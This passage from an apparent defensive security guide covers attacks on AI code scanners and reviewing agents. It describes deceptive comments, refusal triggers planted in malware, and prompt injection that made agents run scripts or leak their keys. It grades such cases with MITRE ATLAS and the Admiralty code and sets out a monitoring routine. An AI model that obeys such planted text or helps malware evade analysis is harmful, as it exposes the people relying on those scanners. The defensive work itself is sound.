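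Scanners can also miss text that is detectable. The eslint publisher put the message in an ordinary variable, where a rule that looks only at comments would miss it. Cloudflare's notices mixed several languages, so a list of English phrases would catch only some of them. Many projects now also contain legitimate instructions for coding agents, and Cloudflare warns that scanners could misclassify harmless AI applications because of overzealous documentation.

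Some evasion techniques contain no message. The misleading function names that Wu and colleagues tested, for example, are also plain text, but a search for instructions would not find them. Talos defines this type of malware by its "natural-language instructions" and makes its claim only about those, so the claim is no reason to worry less about other kinds of evasion.

The search should run on exactly the text the model will receive, after all unpacking and decoding. A rule can then match any message the model can read, as long as someone has written one that recognises it. If an agent opens files on its own, the search needs to run again each time the agent reads something new.

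### Using CAIRN

Talos published CAIRN, the toolkit behind its collection, on 22 September 2026. CAIRN looks for traces of AI in metadata, the information that malware databases hold about a file (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). This includes text extracted from the file, its behaviour in a sandbox and the labels antivirus products gave it. CAIRN doesn't download or run the malware, which makes it fast and fairly safe to use.

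A search starts with up to 24 filters. One, "ai-analysis-evasion", looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Others look for the web addresses of AI providers, programs that run a model locally, or Python code that uses common AI libraries. CAIRN stores the matching files in a small database and sorts them into three tiers with YARA, a standard language for describing patterns in malware.

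| Tier | What CAIRN has found | What a team should record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traces of AI, such as a provider's web address | Nothing yet, because ordinary software has these too |
| 2 | A combination of traces that suggests a purpose, such as evading AI analysis | A lead to investigate |
| 3 | The fingerprint of a named malware family | A sighting, if a real attacker used the family and the sample contains the technique |

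The right-hand column adapts the tiers to the grades used in this report. None of the tiers shows that a technique worked. In its description of the Beers with Talos podcast episode *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, Talos likewise says of AI in malware generally that finding out whether any of it works takes more investigation.

Most of what CAIRN tracks is unrelated to attacks on AI scanners. The first finding Talos released from it was CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware that has four commercial language models vote on its next action. It uses AI but doesn't try to fool it. Help Net Security reports that the copy Talos examined had placeholder access keys, so the researchers never saw it run from start to finish.

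A small team probably doesn't need to run CAIRN. The Talos repository on GitHub has a page for each malware family, and reading the pages for the four evasion families takes much less time than maintaining another tool. The team can also adapt the search terms from the "ai-analysis-evasion" filter in the configuration file for its own repositories and incoming packages. It should try them first on code it trusts, to see how many false alarms they cause.

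A team with a malware analyst can also use the full toolkit to check whether a suspicious file is related to others. CAIRN has a command line and a graph that links files by features such as the account that submitted them, the domains they contact and the AI provider they use. An analyst who finds a message to AI scanners in a package could use it to look for the same author's other work. Shared text alone is weak evidence that files are related, as the nine copies of the FRUITSHELL comment show. Before relying on these searches, the team should check what access to malware databases they require.

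### From a sighting to a measured effect

Cloudflare's method is better for finding out why a message works, because the researchers controlled how many comments they added and had the original scripts for comparison. However, the messages were artificial. Talos started from a wider range of real malware and could follow a technique from one attacker to another, but a single success rate for the best techniques makes it hard to tell which condition made the difference. A good experiment would take messages from real attacks and change one thing at a time.

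A team can do a small version of this by extending the earlier test, which pads a file that has a known flaw. The test now needs four versions of the file: short and long, each with and without a mild comment saying that the code is safe. Cloudflare did not make this comparison for its "bypass zone". If the scanner misses the flaw in both long versions, the problem is size, but if it misses the flaw only when the comment is present, the problem is the comment.

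Each version needs more than one run. If a comment fools the scanner 35% of the time, ten independent runs have only about a 1% chance of showing no failure. If it works 5% of the time, ten runs would show no failure about 60% of the time, so a clean result rules out a large effect but not a small one. The team should also include a few harmless files without the flaw, and count refusals and unusable answers separately from misses.

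None of these tests measures what happened in victims' pipelines. Cloudflare asked models to judge scripts that its rules had already confirmed as bad, and Talos counted test runs. A real pipeline may split the file differently, run other checks first or send doubtful cases to a person. Cloudflare also warns that companies hosting the same models may process requests and responses in ways that change the result.

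Organisations that scan other people's code at scale, such as hosting companies and package registries, are best placed to fill this gap. They could search their archives for files that contain a message to AI tools and that their scanner cleared but they later removed as malicious. Rerunning the same scanner on those files without the message could then show whether the message caused the scanner to clear them.

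## MITRE ATLAS: labels for how real a technique is

MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels the techniques in it by whether researchers or real attackers have used them, much like the four grades of evidence in this report. The labels are useful for a first sorting, but most of them cover broad techniques, and a team can easily read too much into them.

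### What the catalogue contains

MITRE and Microsoft released the catalogue in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with partners including IBM, NVIDIA and the University of Toronto. According to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, more organisations joined for version 2.0 in spring 2021, when the catalogue was renamed ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Its format follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

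A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. For example, "Defense Evasion" means avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. A technique is a way to achieve a tactic's goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Case studies describe how particular attacks or exercises combined techniques, and mitigations are defences. The catalogue has included attacks on malware detectors since at least October 2021, when MITRE (2021) added the case study "Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks" and there were only 15 case studies.

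MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Version 2026.07 of the data file (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics. In August 2026, the training company EC-Council reported 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 35 mitigations and 57 "real-world case studies". At least one of the case studies is an exercise by researchers, so not all 57 are real attacks.

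### The three labels

MITRE added the labels to its data file in September 2025, under the name "Technique Maturity".

| Label | MITRE's definition | Nearest of the four grades |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | "The technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting" | Lab result |
| Demonstrated | Someone has made the technique work against a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or a red-team test | Proof of concept |
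| Realized | "used by a threat actor in a real-world incident" that targeted an AI-enabled system | Sighting or confirmed effect |

The difference between Feasible and Demonstrated depends on what counts as realistic. Flashboom's tests on open models would make it Feasible. Its one before-and-after comparison on GitHub Copilot might make it Demonstrated, though that comparison is the weakest evidence in the paper.

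MITRE defines maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". Its announcement doesn't explain who weighs the evidence, how much is enough or what would change a label. MITRE's data file gives each label as a single word, with no link to the case that justifies it, so readers can't check the reasoning.

The file's modification dates aren't much help in spotting changed labels. Entries as different as "Evade AI Model" and "Malicious Link" share the date 27 May 2026, which looks like a bulk edit. The best way to spot a changed label is to compare two releases of the file. But a change to Realized may mean that MITRE has processed an old incident, not that attackers have just adopted the technique.

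A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different labels. "Manipulate AI Model" is Realized, as is its sub-technique for embedding malware in a model file. But the sub-technique "Poison AI Model", which covers changing a model's weights to alter its behaviour, is only Demonstrated. The broader entry would mislead someone worried about a poisoned vulnerability detector, so it's worth looking up the narrowest entry that fits.

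### From a technique to its source

Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) is the most relevant entry for a tool that reads strangers' code. MITRE's definition mentions databases and websites, but it is broad enough to include code comments and pull request descriptions. The entry's number is a safer search term than its name because the full title is just "Indirect".

A May 2026 copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS entries, shows the label as "demonstrated". The entry links to a case study called "OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection", dated 3 February 2026 and marked as an exercise. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make OpenClaw run a malicious script without the user noticing.

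The last step is to read the primary source for the case study, HiddenLayer's own report. A team should check it for OpenClaw's version and permissions and the number of attempts, because the team can't infer these from the label. By the grades used here, the exercise is a proof of concept. Although OpenClaw isn't a code reviewer, a code-review agent that can run commands has a similar weakness if it reads text from strangers.

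MITRE published its investigation of the OpenClaw agent on 9 February (Sundar, 2026), six days after the date on the case study.

The linked case study may not be the reason for the label. PromptRiskDB also lists the HiddenLayer exercise under direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the model. That entry is labelled "realized", which an exercise can't justify, so the label must have another basis. PromptRiskDB shows the parent entry, LLM Prompt Injection, as "realized" too. A report that cites only the parent could therefore give the impression that MITRE had confirmed real attacks through files and web pages.

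The "demonstrated" label for indirect injection was arguably out of date by May. A real attacker had already put hidden instructions for AI coding assistants in the SANDWORM_MODE worm. MITRE may want evidence that such instructions reached an AI system, or it may not have reviewed the case yet. Either way, a label below Realized is weak evidence that attackers aren't using a technique.

### Labels for three attacks on code-analysis tools

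**Deceptive comments** are closest in effect to Evade AI Model, which MITRE labels Realized. That entry covers data that stops a model from correctly identifying its input, and its description mentions AI-based malware detection. But it also covers deepfakes that fool biometric checks, so the label could be based entirely on cases unrelated to code. MITRE lists the technique only for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score their input. Most new code-review tools use generative models, but a search of the file limited to generative AI would miss this entry.

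Judging by MITRE's definition, which requires use but not success, Realized is still the right label for deceptive comments. The publisher of the eslint package and the people who copied the FRUITSHELL comment were real attackers, though it's debatable whether they targeted an AI system, since no one knows whether their messages ever reached an AI scanner. Cloudflare's case is the best evidence of such targeting, because the "Notice to AI" scripts ran on a service whose owner audits customers' code.

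**Refusal triggers** should be labelled Realized as well. The attackers behind Hades put one in working malware, and UAC-0099 put one in a script meant for a target in Ukraine. The same objection applies, since nobody outside the target is known to have confirmed that the target used an AI scanner. A very strict reading would label the technique only Demonstrated, based on JFrog's test, but it would also keep many real attacks out of the top category, because victims rarely publish a list of their defences.

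Refusal triggers are harder to place in ATLAS. The attacker's goal is clearly Defense Evasion. Evade AI Model is a loose fit, because the attack may work by getting the guardrail to correctly recognise forbidden text. Indirect prompt injection isn't quite right either, because the model doesn't have to follow any instruction. A team searching ATLAS for this technique should try several entries.

**Takeover of a reviewing agent** is best labelled Demonstrated. In Comment and Control, researchers made Claude Code Security Review publish its own access keys. The fork in which someone got an AI bot to propose malicious code comes closest to a real attack, but that person's intent is unknown.

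An attack like this uses several ATLAS techniques in a row, and some have a higher label than the whole attack should get. "Unsecured Credentials" is labeled Realized, for example, but intruders were searching computers for stored passwords long before AI agents existed, so that step alone doesn't justify labeling the whole takeover Realized.

### How a high label can mislead

The table lists the labels alongside the best evidence on whether each technique works. We made the judgments in the third column by applying MITRE's definitions; they are not MITRE's own.

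| Technique | MITRE's label for the nearest entry | Label that the definitions support | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive comments | Realized (Evade AI Model) | Realized | Little effect on most models in Thornton's and Cloudflare's tests |
| Refusal triggers | Realized (Evade AI Model, a loose fit) | Realized | Claude and Gemini's API gave no verdict in JFrog's test of one file |
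| Takeover of a reviewing agent | Demonstrated (indirect prompt injection, as of May 2026) | Demonstrated | Repeated successes by researchers against named products |

The takeover has the best evidence of working against real tools, even though it has the lowest label. A team that defended against Realized techniques first would spend its time on comments that most models ignore, while its reviewing agent still had access to passwords.

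The optimised strings that Sun and colleagues tested are an even clearer example. ATLAS would label them only Feasible, because the experiment took place in a research setting. But when placed in a comment, they made GPT-4o miss most of the flaws it had previously detected, while the ordinary false assurances in Thornton's study had little effect. Attackers could also start using the strings tomorrow, and the label would change only after someone noticed and reported it.

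MITRE uses Realized for both successful attacks and attempts. In its entry on poisoned tools for AI agents, MITRE writes that attackers have "successfully used" a malicious MCP server to steal private data. By the grades used here, that would be a confirmed effect, because the entry describes harm and not just an attempt. A message in an npm package would get the same label even if no scanner had ever read it. To tell successful attacks from attempts, a team has to read the description and follow its references.

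A single label per technique also hides some of the evidence. Refusal triggers, for example, have both a sighting and a proof of concept, from different people. The Realized label doesn't show whether anyone has tested the technique. A team's own notes should record sightings and tests in separate columns, with the ATLAS label in a third.

### How incidents reach ATLAS

Case studies come from public reports, exercises and user submissions. MITRE runs a separate scheme for incidents that organisations don't want to publish. According to MITRE, anyone can report an incident through a public website, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. SecurityWeek reports that MITRE considers organisations for membership after they submit an incident.

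The scheme started in 2024. MITRE (2024) lists what is useful to share about an incident: the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the attack. The reports use STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging threat information between security programs. MITRE compares the scheme to its work on CVE, whose records are public, but most teams will never see an incident shared within the group.

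This could matter a lot for AI code-analysis tools. A company whose scanner let malware through after a refusal has good reasons not to announce it, so an anonymous report might be the only record. Members could then know of a confirmed effect that the public catalogue doesn't show. A team that finds such a case in its own logs should consider submitting it, because other defenders lack this kind of evidence and the team may get access to their reports in return.

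Faster sharing was one of the aims that MITRE (2025) set for that year's Secure AI programme, along with vulnerability reports that other people can reproduce. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe the results, published on 6 May 2026:

- The programme helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.
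- The website has a filter for the maturity labels and new ways to propose techniques, case studies and corrections.
- MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.
- A new type of publication, the Rapid Response Report, covers major incidents before the slower work of updating the catalogue is finished.

The monthly updates and the rapid reports are the most useful changes for monitoring. The filter is convenient, but it depends on labels whose basis MITRE hasn't explained.

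Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, mostly banks, security companies and large technology firms. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, is among them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not. Those three may share incidents with MITRE in other ways, but an attack on Claude Code or Codex might not reach ATLAS even if the vendor knows about it.

### The AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database

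Two other public collections partly overlap with ATLAS. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases, largely from news reports, in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did. The AI Vulnerability Database, whose entry on Cylance was more informative than a CVE record, describes weaknesses in models and AI systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

The next table shows where four cases would probably fit, based on the purpose of each collection. It does not list existing entries.

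| Case | ATLAS | AI Incident Database | AI Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to scanners in the eslint package | Case study of a real attack | Poor fit, because no AI error is known to have contributed to the theft | Poor fit until someone shows that a tool is vulnerable to it |
| JFrog's refusal test | Exercise | Poor fit, because nobody was harmed | Good fit |
| Friendly Fire attack on Claude Code and Codex | Exercise | Poor fit, for the same reason | Good fit, even without a CVE number |
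| Instruction in jqwik to delete tests and code | Possible case study, though the motive was protest | Good fit if an agent obeyed | Possible fit for an agent that obeyed |

ATLAS is the best choice for a team that follows only one of the three, because it covers both real attacks and demonstrations and now changes monthly. The AI Vulnerability Database is worth searching by product name before buying a tool. The AI Incident Database is probably the slowest source on this subject, since someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI tool's mistake and make it public.

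## A monitoring routine for a small team

Two people with other duties should be able to keep up with new attacks on AI code-analysis tools in about two hours a week if software handles the daily checks. One, the monitoring owner, reads the reports and keeps a log. The other, the tool owner, can change the tools' settings. The example throughout is an invented company with two AI code-analysis tools.

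### Start with an inventory

The inventory should cover every tool that uses a model to read code, including coding agents on developers' laptops and bots that sort issues. WeLiveSecurity recommends finding out what each tool inspects, where it sits in the decision chain, and what happens when it refuses or can't finish. It also warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to other programs, such as unpackers, so the inventory should list those programs too.

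| | Pull request reviewer | Package scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor chooses it and may change it | Hosted model, version fixed by the company |
| What it reads | Changed code, description, project instructions | Every file in a new dependency |
| Who can write that text | Anyone who can open a pull request | Anyone who can publish a package |
| What it may do | Post comments | Clear a package for installation |
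| Other programs it calls | None | An unpacker |
| If the model refuses | No comments appear | Reports "no findings", and the package passes |
| If a file is too long | Unknown | Cuts off the end |

The last two rows are usually the hardest to fill in, because product documentation tends to describe what happens when everything works. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry as long as someone then asks the vendor or runs a test.

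This inventory already shows that the package scanner is the bigger worry. It reads files from strangers, its verdict decides what gets installed, and it treats a refusal as a pass. The company can fix that without reading any threat reports.

### Write down what monitoring must answer

The company can derive four questions from its inventory:

1. Has anyone used or demonstrated a way to make a package scanner give no verdict, or a false clean one?
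2. Can text in a pull request make our reviewer do anything besides comment?
3. Has either vendor changed the model, the default permissions or the handling of refusals?
4. Has anyone tested an attack on the model our scanner uses, or on a close relative of it?

Each answer could lead to a specific change. A "yes" to the first question would change the rule for passing packages, and a "yes" to the third would mean repeating old tests. The second question is fairly minor while the reviewer can only comment, but it would become the most important if someone allowed the reviewer to merge code.

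The team can skip news that isn't relevant to any of the questions. That rules out most articles about AI and security, including nearly everything on AI-written phishing emails.

### Recurring threat reports

Several organisations publish regular summaries of attacks. These help the team catch cases it missed, but most of their content is about other subjects.

Google calls its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) a quarterly report. The February edition mostly covers how attackers use AI. It describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, and malware that uses Gemini to write part of its code. The item closest to code analysis is about a China-based group that used Gemini to build its own code-auditing tool.

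Google also reports that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on leading AI models by the advanced hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks. That finding doesn't cover attacks on a customer's pipeline, such as a message hidden in an npm package, so it doesn't show that code scanners are safe.

ESET publishes a threat report every six months. The first report for 2026 includes an analysis of 900,000 "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities (ESET, 2026). The report covers December 2025 to May 2026, so it ends just before the Hades packages appeared in June. Anyone relying on half-yearly reports would have had to wait for the next one to read about refusal triggers.

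CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, publishes threat briefs and has no product to sell. The brief covering August 2026 also deals with subjects such as election disinformation. It draws on other organisations' findings, so a team can use it to find primary reports but not as independent confirmation of them.

A keyword search is enough for all of these reports. Searching for "prompt injection", "scanner", "code review", "refusal" and "guardrail" should find most of the relevant passages in about ten minutes.

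### Sharing groups in late 2026

Sharing groups can provide unpublished information, such as a scanner failure that a company wants to keep private. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), whose members exchange warnings about threats. No known group of this kind is devoted to attacks on AI code-analysis tools.

The US government has been planning an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI since July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, a Commerce Department centre for AI standards and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a CISA official called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The center is not known to have launched since then.

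A private organisation already uses the same name as the federal centre. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced an opening webinar for October 2025. Before joining, a team should ask what the organisation has shared recently.

The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that it brings together AI companies, security companies and critical infrastructure providers such as banks and utilities. They coordinate the checking and fixing of software vulnerabilities to avoid duplicating work. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* likewise describes a group for sharing flaws that AI systems have found. Neither account mentions attacks on the AI tools themselves, so even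 a member might learn little about such attacks from Gold Eagle.

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another scheme, the Open Secure AI Alliance's Shared AI Findings Exchange, which was still a proposal in August. The exchange sounds closer to what a code-analysis team needs and is worth checking again in early 2027.

For now, the best choice is probably the existing ISAC for the team's own industry. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for this approach. IT-ISAC would benefit from its adoption, but the federal centre's slow progress has strengthened the argument. A team with its own incident to report can also use MITRE's sharing scheme.

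CISA (2025) has a playbook for companies that want to share AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. It covers how shared information is protected and what CISA does with it. But CISA may not be central to the government's work on AI, as it is not part of the latest federal AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

Legal risk also limits what members tell each other. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for critical infrastructure lacks the liability protections of its predecessor. Companies may therefore not disclose the failures that others most need to know about. Before an incident occurs, a team should agree with its lawyers on what it may share.

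### What to check, and how often

| Source | Good for | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories and release notes for each tool in the inventory | Flaws, fixes and changed defaults | Daily, by automatic alert | Tool owner |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | Real attacks on flaws with a CVE number | Daily, by automatic alert | Tool owner |
| OSV, through OSV-Scanner | Known malicious packages | On every pull request | Developer who opened it |
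| CVE, NVD and GitHub Advisory Database, by tool name | Records missing from the vendor's own notices | Weekly | Tool owner |
| Research blogs of Socket, StepSecurity, JFrog, ESET and similar companies | Sightings | Weekly | Monitoring owner |
| Security news sites | Links to primary reports | Weekly | Monitoring owner |
| arXiv searches and citation alerts | Lab results | Weekly | Monitoring owner |
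| MITRE ATLAS, and Talos's pages on evasion malware | New techniques and links between cases | Monthly | Monitoring owner |
| Google, CERT-EU and ESET threat reports | Cases the team missed | Monthly, if there is a new edition | Monitoring owner |
| Industry ISAC or other sharing group | Unpublished incidents | As messages arrive | Monitoring owner |
| Lists of accepted conference papers | Lab results, often with vendors' replies | By conference season | Monitoring owner |
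| System cards and bug-bounty exclusions | Weaknesses that the vendor doesn't plan to announce | When the model or the rules change | Tool owner |

A team without time for all of this should still check the advisories and release notes for product flaws, OSV for known malware, the research blogs for new sightings, and the arXiv searches for new experiments.

After six months, the monitoring owner can review the log and drop any source that hasn't led to a test, a change or a useful question. The vendors' advisories are an exception, because a feed that has no posts for months may still carry an important notice later.

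### Grading sources with the Admiralty code

The Admiralty code rates the source of each item with a letter and the information with a number. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends it for cyber threat intelligence.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
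|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean "unknown", so they aren't the worst grades. In older NATO wording reproduced by Valentina Dragos, F refers to a source the user has not used before. An unknown researcher who publishes a malicious file for anyone to inspect could reasonably get F2, then F1 once someone independently confirms the finding.

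The letter and the number are supposed to be independent, but analysts tend to give matching grades such as A1 or C3. Grading the claim before looking at who published it can help prevent this. People also interpret mismatched codes such as A5 inconsistently, so each grade in the log needs a sentence of explanation.

The Admiralty code rates how far to believe a claim. It doesn't replace the four grades of evidence, which describe what the claim would prove if true. For example, "B2 sighting" means that a usually reliable source has reported an attacker using the technique, and that the report is probably true.

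An attack can also be well confirmed but have little practical effect. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes a version of Amazon's Q coding extension that contained malicious instructions to delete local files and cloud systems. The case received a CVE number, although errors in the code prevented it from running properly. A team could confirm all of this without finding evidence that the attack destroyed anything.

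### Counting repeated stories once

The monitoring owner counts sources by following each article's links back to someone who had the malicious file, ran the test or saw the logs. Articles that lead to the same person count as one source and need only one entry in the monitoring log, with the primary report at the top and the other articles underneath.

GuardBreaker, for example, is a refusal trigger that ESET found in a script used by the hacking group UAC-0099. The Russian news site SecurityLab, Help Net Security, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) and Xakep all covered it between 30 August and 4 September. ITmedia later summarised ESET's full article. All five reports belong under one ESET entry in the log.

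New quotes can make a news story that repeats an earlier report look like independent confirmation. Help Net Security included new comments from an executive at ESET, the company that made the discovery. The Hacker News quoted Socket, a separate company, but Socket was talking about the Hades packages in June. Xakep gives a similar explanation of how a scanner can confuse data with instructions but doesn't name Socket, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of ESET's finding.

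A second source for GuardBreaker would be another company that had analysed its own copy of the script. Ukraine's response team had already described the infection chain in a July advisory, but this confirms only that the group used the malware. The advisory would also need to mention the comment to confirm it.

The team should count sources separately for each claim. Socket and StepSecurity both examined the Hades packages, so together they can confirm that the packages contained text aimed at AI scanners. They disagree about what the text said, so a claim about its purpose should get a lower grade than the claim that it existed.

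Repetition is a wider problem in threat reporting. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used a language model to sort 13,308 public threat reports from two decades. They say the picture of who attacks whom is fragmented because reporting standards are inconsistent and structured data is lacking. A small team can't fix that, but it can avoid counting several articles about the same discovery as separate discoveries.

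### Reading reports from companies that sell something

Most sightings of real attacks come from security companies, because their customers and scanners supply them with malicious files. A team that ignored commercial sources would miss nearly all of this evidence.

The sales motive usually affects the headline and the recommendations more than the technical details. Malware researchers rarely gain from inventing a file, because rivals can ask to see it. Exaggerating how new a file is carries much less risk and brings publicity. Recorded Future counts four "first-ever" claims about AI malware and AI attacks between July and November 2025, and researchers later questioned many of them. PromptLock was described as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to come from an academic paper.

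Recorded Future also has products to sell, and its article ends by recommending the company's own malware service. The article's criticism of the hype is still convincing because it discusses the cases by name, so readers can check them.

Recorded Future's proposed five-level scale is less useful here because it measures how far attackers have built AI into their operations. FRUITSHELL, the script with the widely copied message to AI tools, is only at level 2, although it is more relevant to a code scanner than most of the malware ranked above it.

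ESET's article on GuardBreaker ends by promoting managed detection services, in which outside experts watch a customer's systems. A team can accept the finding and still decide it doesn't need the service. A team can more easily trust the advice not to let one model decide whether code is safe, because following it doesn't require buying anything from ESET.

A company's statement is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. For example, Anthropic's warning that its security reviewer was not hardened against prompt injection is more believable than the same claim from a competitor.

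### GuardBreaker, from headline to decision

Suppose the monitoring owner at the invented company reads The Hacker News' story on 1 September.

**1. The owner finds the primary report.** The story links to ESET's posts on X, which are all that ESET has published so far. The owner logs them and adds ESET's full article when it appears on 10 September. The article gives more context but still counts as the same source.

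**2. Grade the evidence.** It helps to split the story into separate claims:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UAC-0099 put the refusal trigger in a malicious script | B2, sighting | ESET had the script and published an image of the comment, but there is no known independent analysis |
| The group expected the target to use an AI scanner | B3 | This is ESET's inference, and adding a comment costs an attacker almost nothing |
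| Text like this can make an AI product refuse | B3, proof of concept | JFrog saw refusals with a similar file but reported no run without the planted text |
| The trick leaves malware unnoticed in real use | C6 | RBC-Ukraine wrote this, but ESET had described only what the attackers wanted |

The letters are the invented team's judgments, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

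**3. Checking exposure.** This takes a minute with the inventory. The package scanner is exposed because it reads code comments and passes a file after a refusal. The reviewer is much less exposed because after a refusal it only fails to post review comments, and a person still has to approve the change. The item stays open even though the company doesn't use VBScript, the language of the malicious script, because the same code comment would work just as well in Python or JavaScript.

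**4. The tool owner tests it safely.** They make a test copy of the scanner return a fixed refusal in place of the model's answer. The package passes, which confirms the inventory entry. They don't need to copy the attackers' text, and sending it to a hosted model could get the company's account flagged.

**5. Decide.** The team can change something, ask the vendor, watch for more evidence or close the item. The company changes the scanner so that it holds any file without a complete report. It also asks the reviewer's vendor how a refusal appears on the pull request. It doesn't replace the model, because the fault is in the software around it.

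**6. Record it.** The entry should be short enough that someone will actually write it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Refusal trigger in a code comment |
| Primary report | ESET, posts on X and article of 10 September 2026 |
| Real use | B2 sighting |
| Shown to work | JFrog's test of a similar file, B3 |
| Our exposure | Package scanner, confirmed by test on 2 September |
| Decision | Hold files without a complete report; question sent to the reviewer's vendor |
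| Responsible | Tool owner |
| Next review | 1 December 2026, or sooner if the scanner's model changes |

**7. Set a review date.** Three months is reasonable for an item the team has already acted on. At the review, the tool owner repeats the test and checks whether the vendor has replied.

News about the attackers isn't a reason to close the item early. Police in Australia have arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to earlier Shai-Hulud attacks, according to The Hacker News. But other people could still repeat the attack, because the worm's source code leaked in May and anyone can copy a comment.

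Reading and grading should take less than an hour, and changing the scanner perhaps half a day. If an item doesn't match anything in the inventory, the team can stop at the third step and add one line to the log.

### What the change is worth

Suppose the scanner receives ten malicious files a week. Four contain text meant to cause a refusal, and the scanner refuses to analyze two of them. It catches 90% of the files it reads.

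The tool therefore reads eight files and catches 7.2 of them on average. If the company lets refused files through, it misses the other two as well, for a total of 2.8 missed files a week. If refused files go to an analyst who catches both, the total caught rises to 9.2.

| Situation | Caught, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Refused files pass | 7.2 |
| Refused files pass, but the scanner catches everything it reads | 8.0 |
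| An analyst checks the refused files and catches one of the two | 8.2 |
| Nothing causes a refusal | 9.0 |
| An analyst checks the refused files and catches both | 9.2 |

The present scanner with a mediocre analyst behind it would do better than even a perfect scanner on its own. Buying a better model in response to GuardBreaker would be a poor use of a company's money unless the new model also refused less often.

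The attackers' text helps the company if the analyst catches a larger share of malicious files than the scanner does, because a refusal sends the file to the analyst. If *N* malicious files arrive and *R* of them cause a refusal, the company catches *t*(*N* − *R*) + *aR* of them, where *t* is the share the scanner catches of the files it reads and *a* is the share the analyst catches of the refused files.

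Sending refusals to the analyst also helps more if the trick spreads. If all ten files contained the text and it worked in half of them, the company would catch an average of 4.5 files if it let refusals pass and 9.5 if it sent them to the analyst.

The analyst's time goes mostly to harmless files. Suppose 1,000 of them arrive each week and 1% cause a refusal. With two other files, the analyst has 12 to check, which takes three hours at 15 minutes each. At 5%, the analyst would have 52 files and need 13 hours, which is too much for a small team. The company would then need fixed rules or a second model to clear most of the files first. It should measure its own refusal rate for a week or two before assigning anyone to this work.

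### When a lab result is enough

For many techniques, it makes sense to wait for evidence of real use before acting, but a lab result alone can justify action if the fix is easy or the possible damage is large.

In borderline cases, a fix that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* pays for itself, roughly, when the chance of the attack succeeding over the period is greater than *C*/*L*. For a fix that costs $400 and an incident that would cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.4%, or one in 250. Nobody knows the true probability, but a team can usually judge whether it is higher than that. If the fix stops only half of the attacks, the threshold doubles.

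| | Limited damage | Large damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fix | Make the change | Make the change today |
| Expensive fix | Record it and wait for more evidence | Test it on your own tool, and reduce what the tool may do in the meantime |

Thornton's evidence for telling a model to treat comments as untrusted is modest, but the change takes minutes and is easy to undo. Removing all comments is just as quick but less clearly a good idea, since Cloudflare's results suggest that some models would lose a useful warning sign. The team should weigh such side effects along with the effort a fix takes.

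The optimised strings that Sun and colleagues tested belong in the "expensive fix" row, because some of them survive comment removal and no single change stops them all. For the company's reviewer, which only advises a person, the right decision is to record the result and wait. The package scanner, however, decides alone what gets installed, so the company could add a sandbox or a set of fixed rules as a second check, which would also protect against unpublished attacks.

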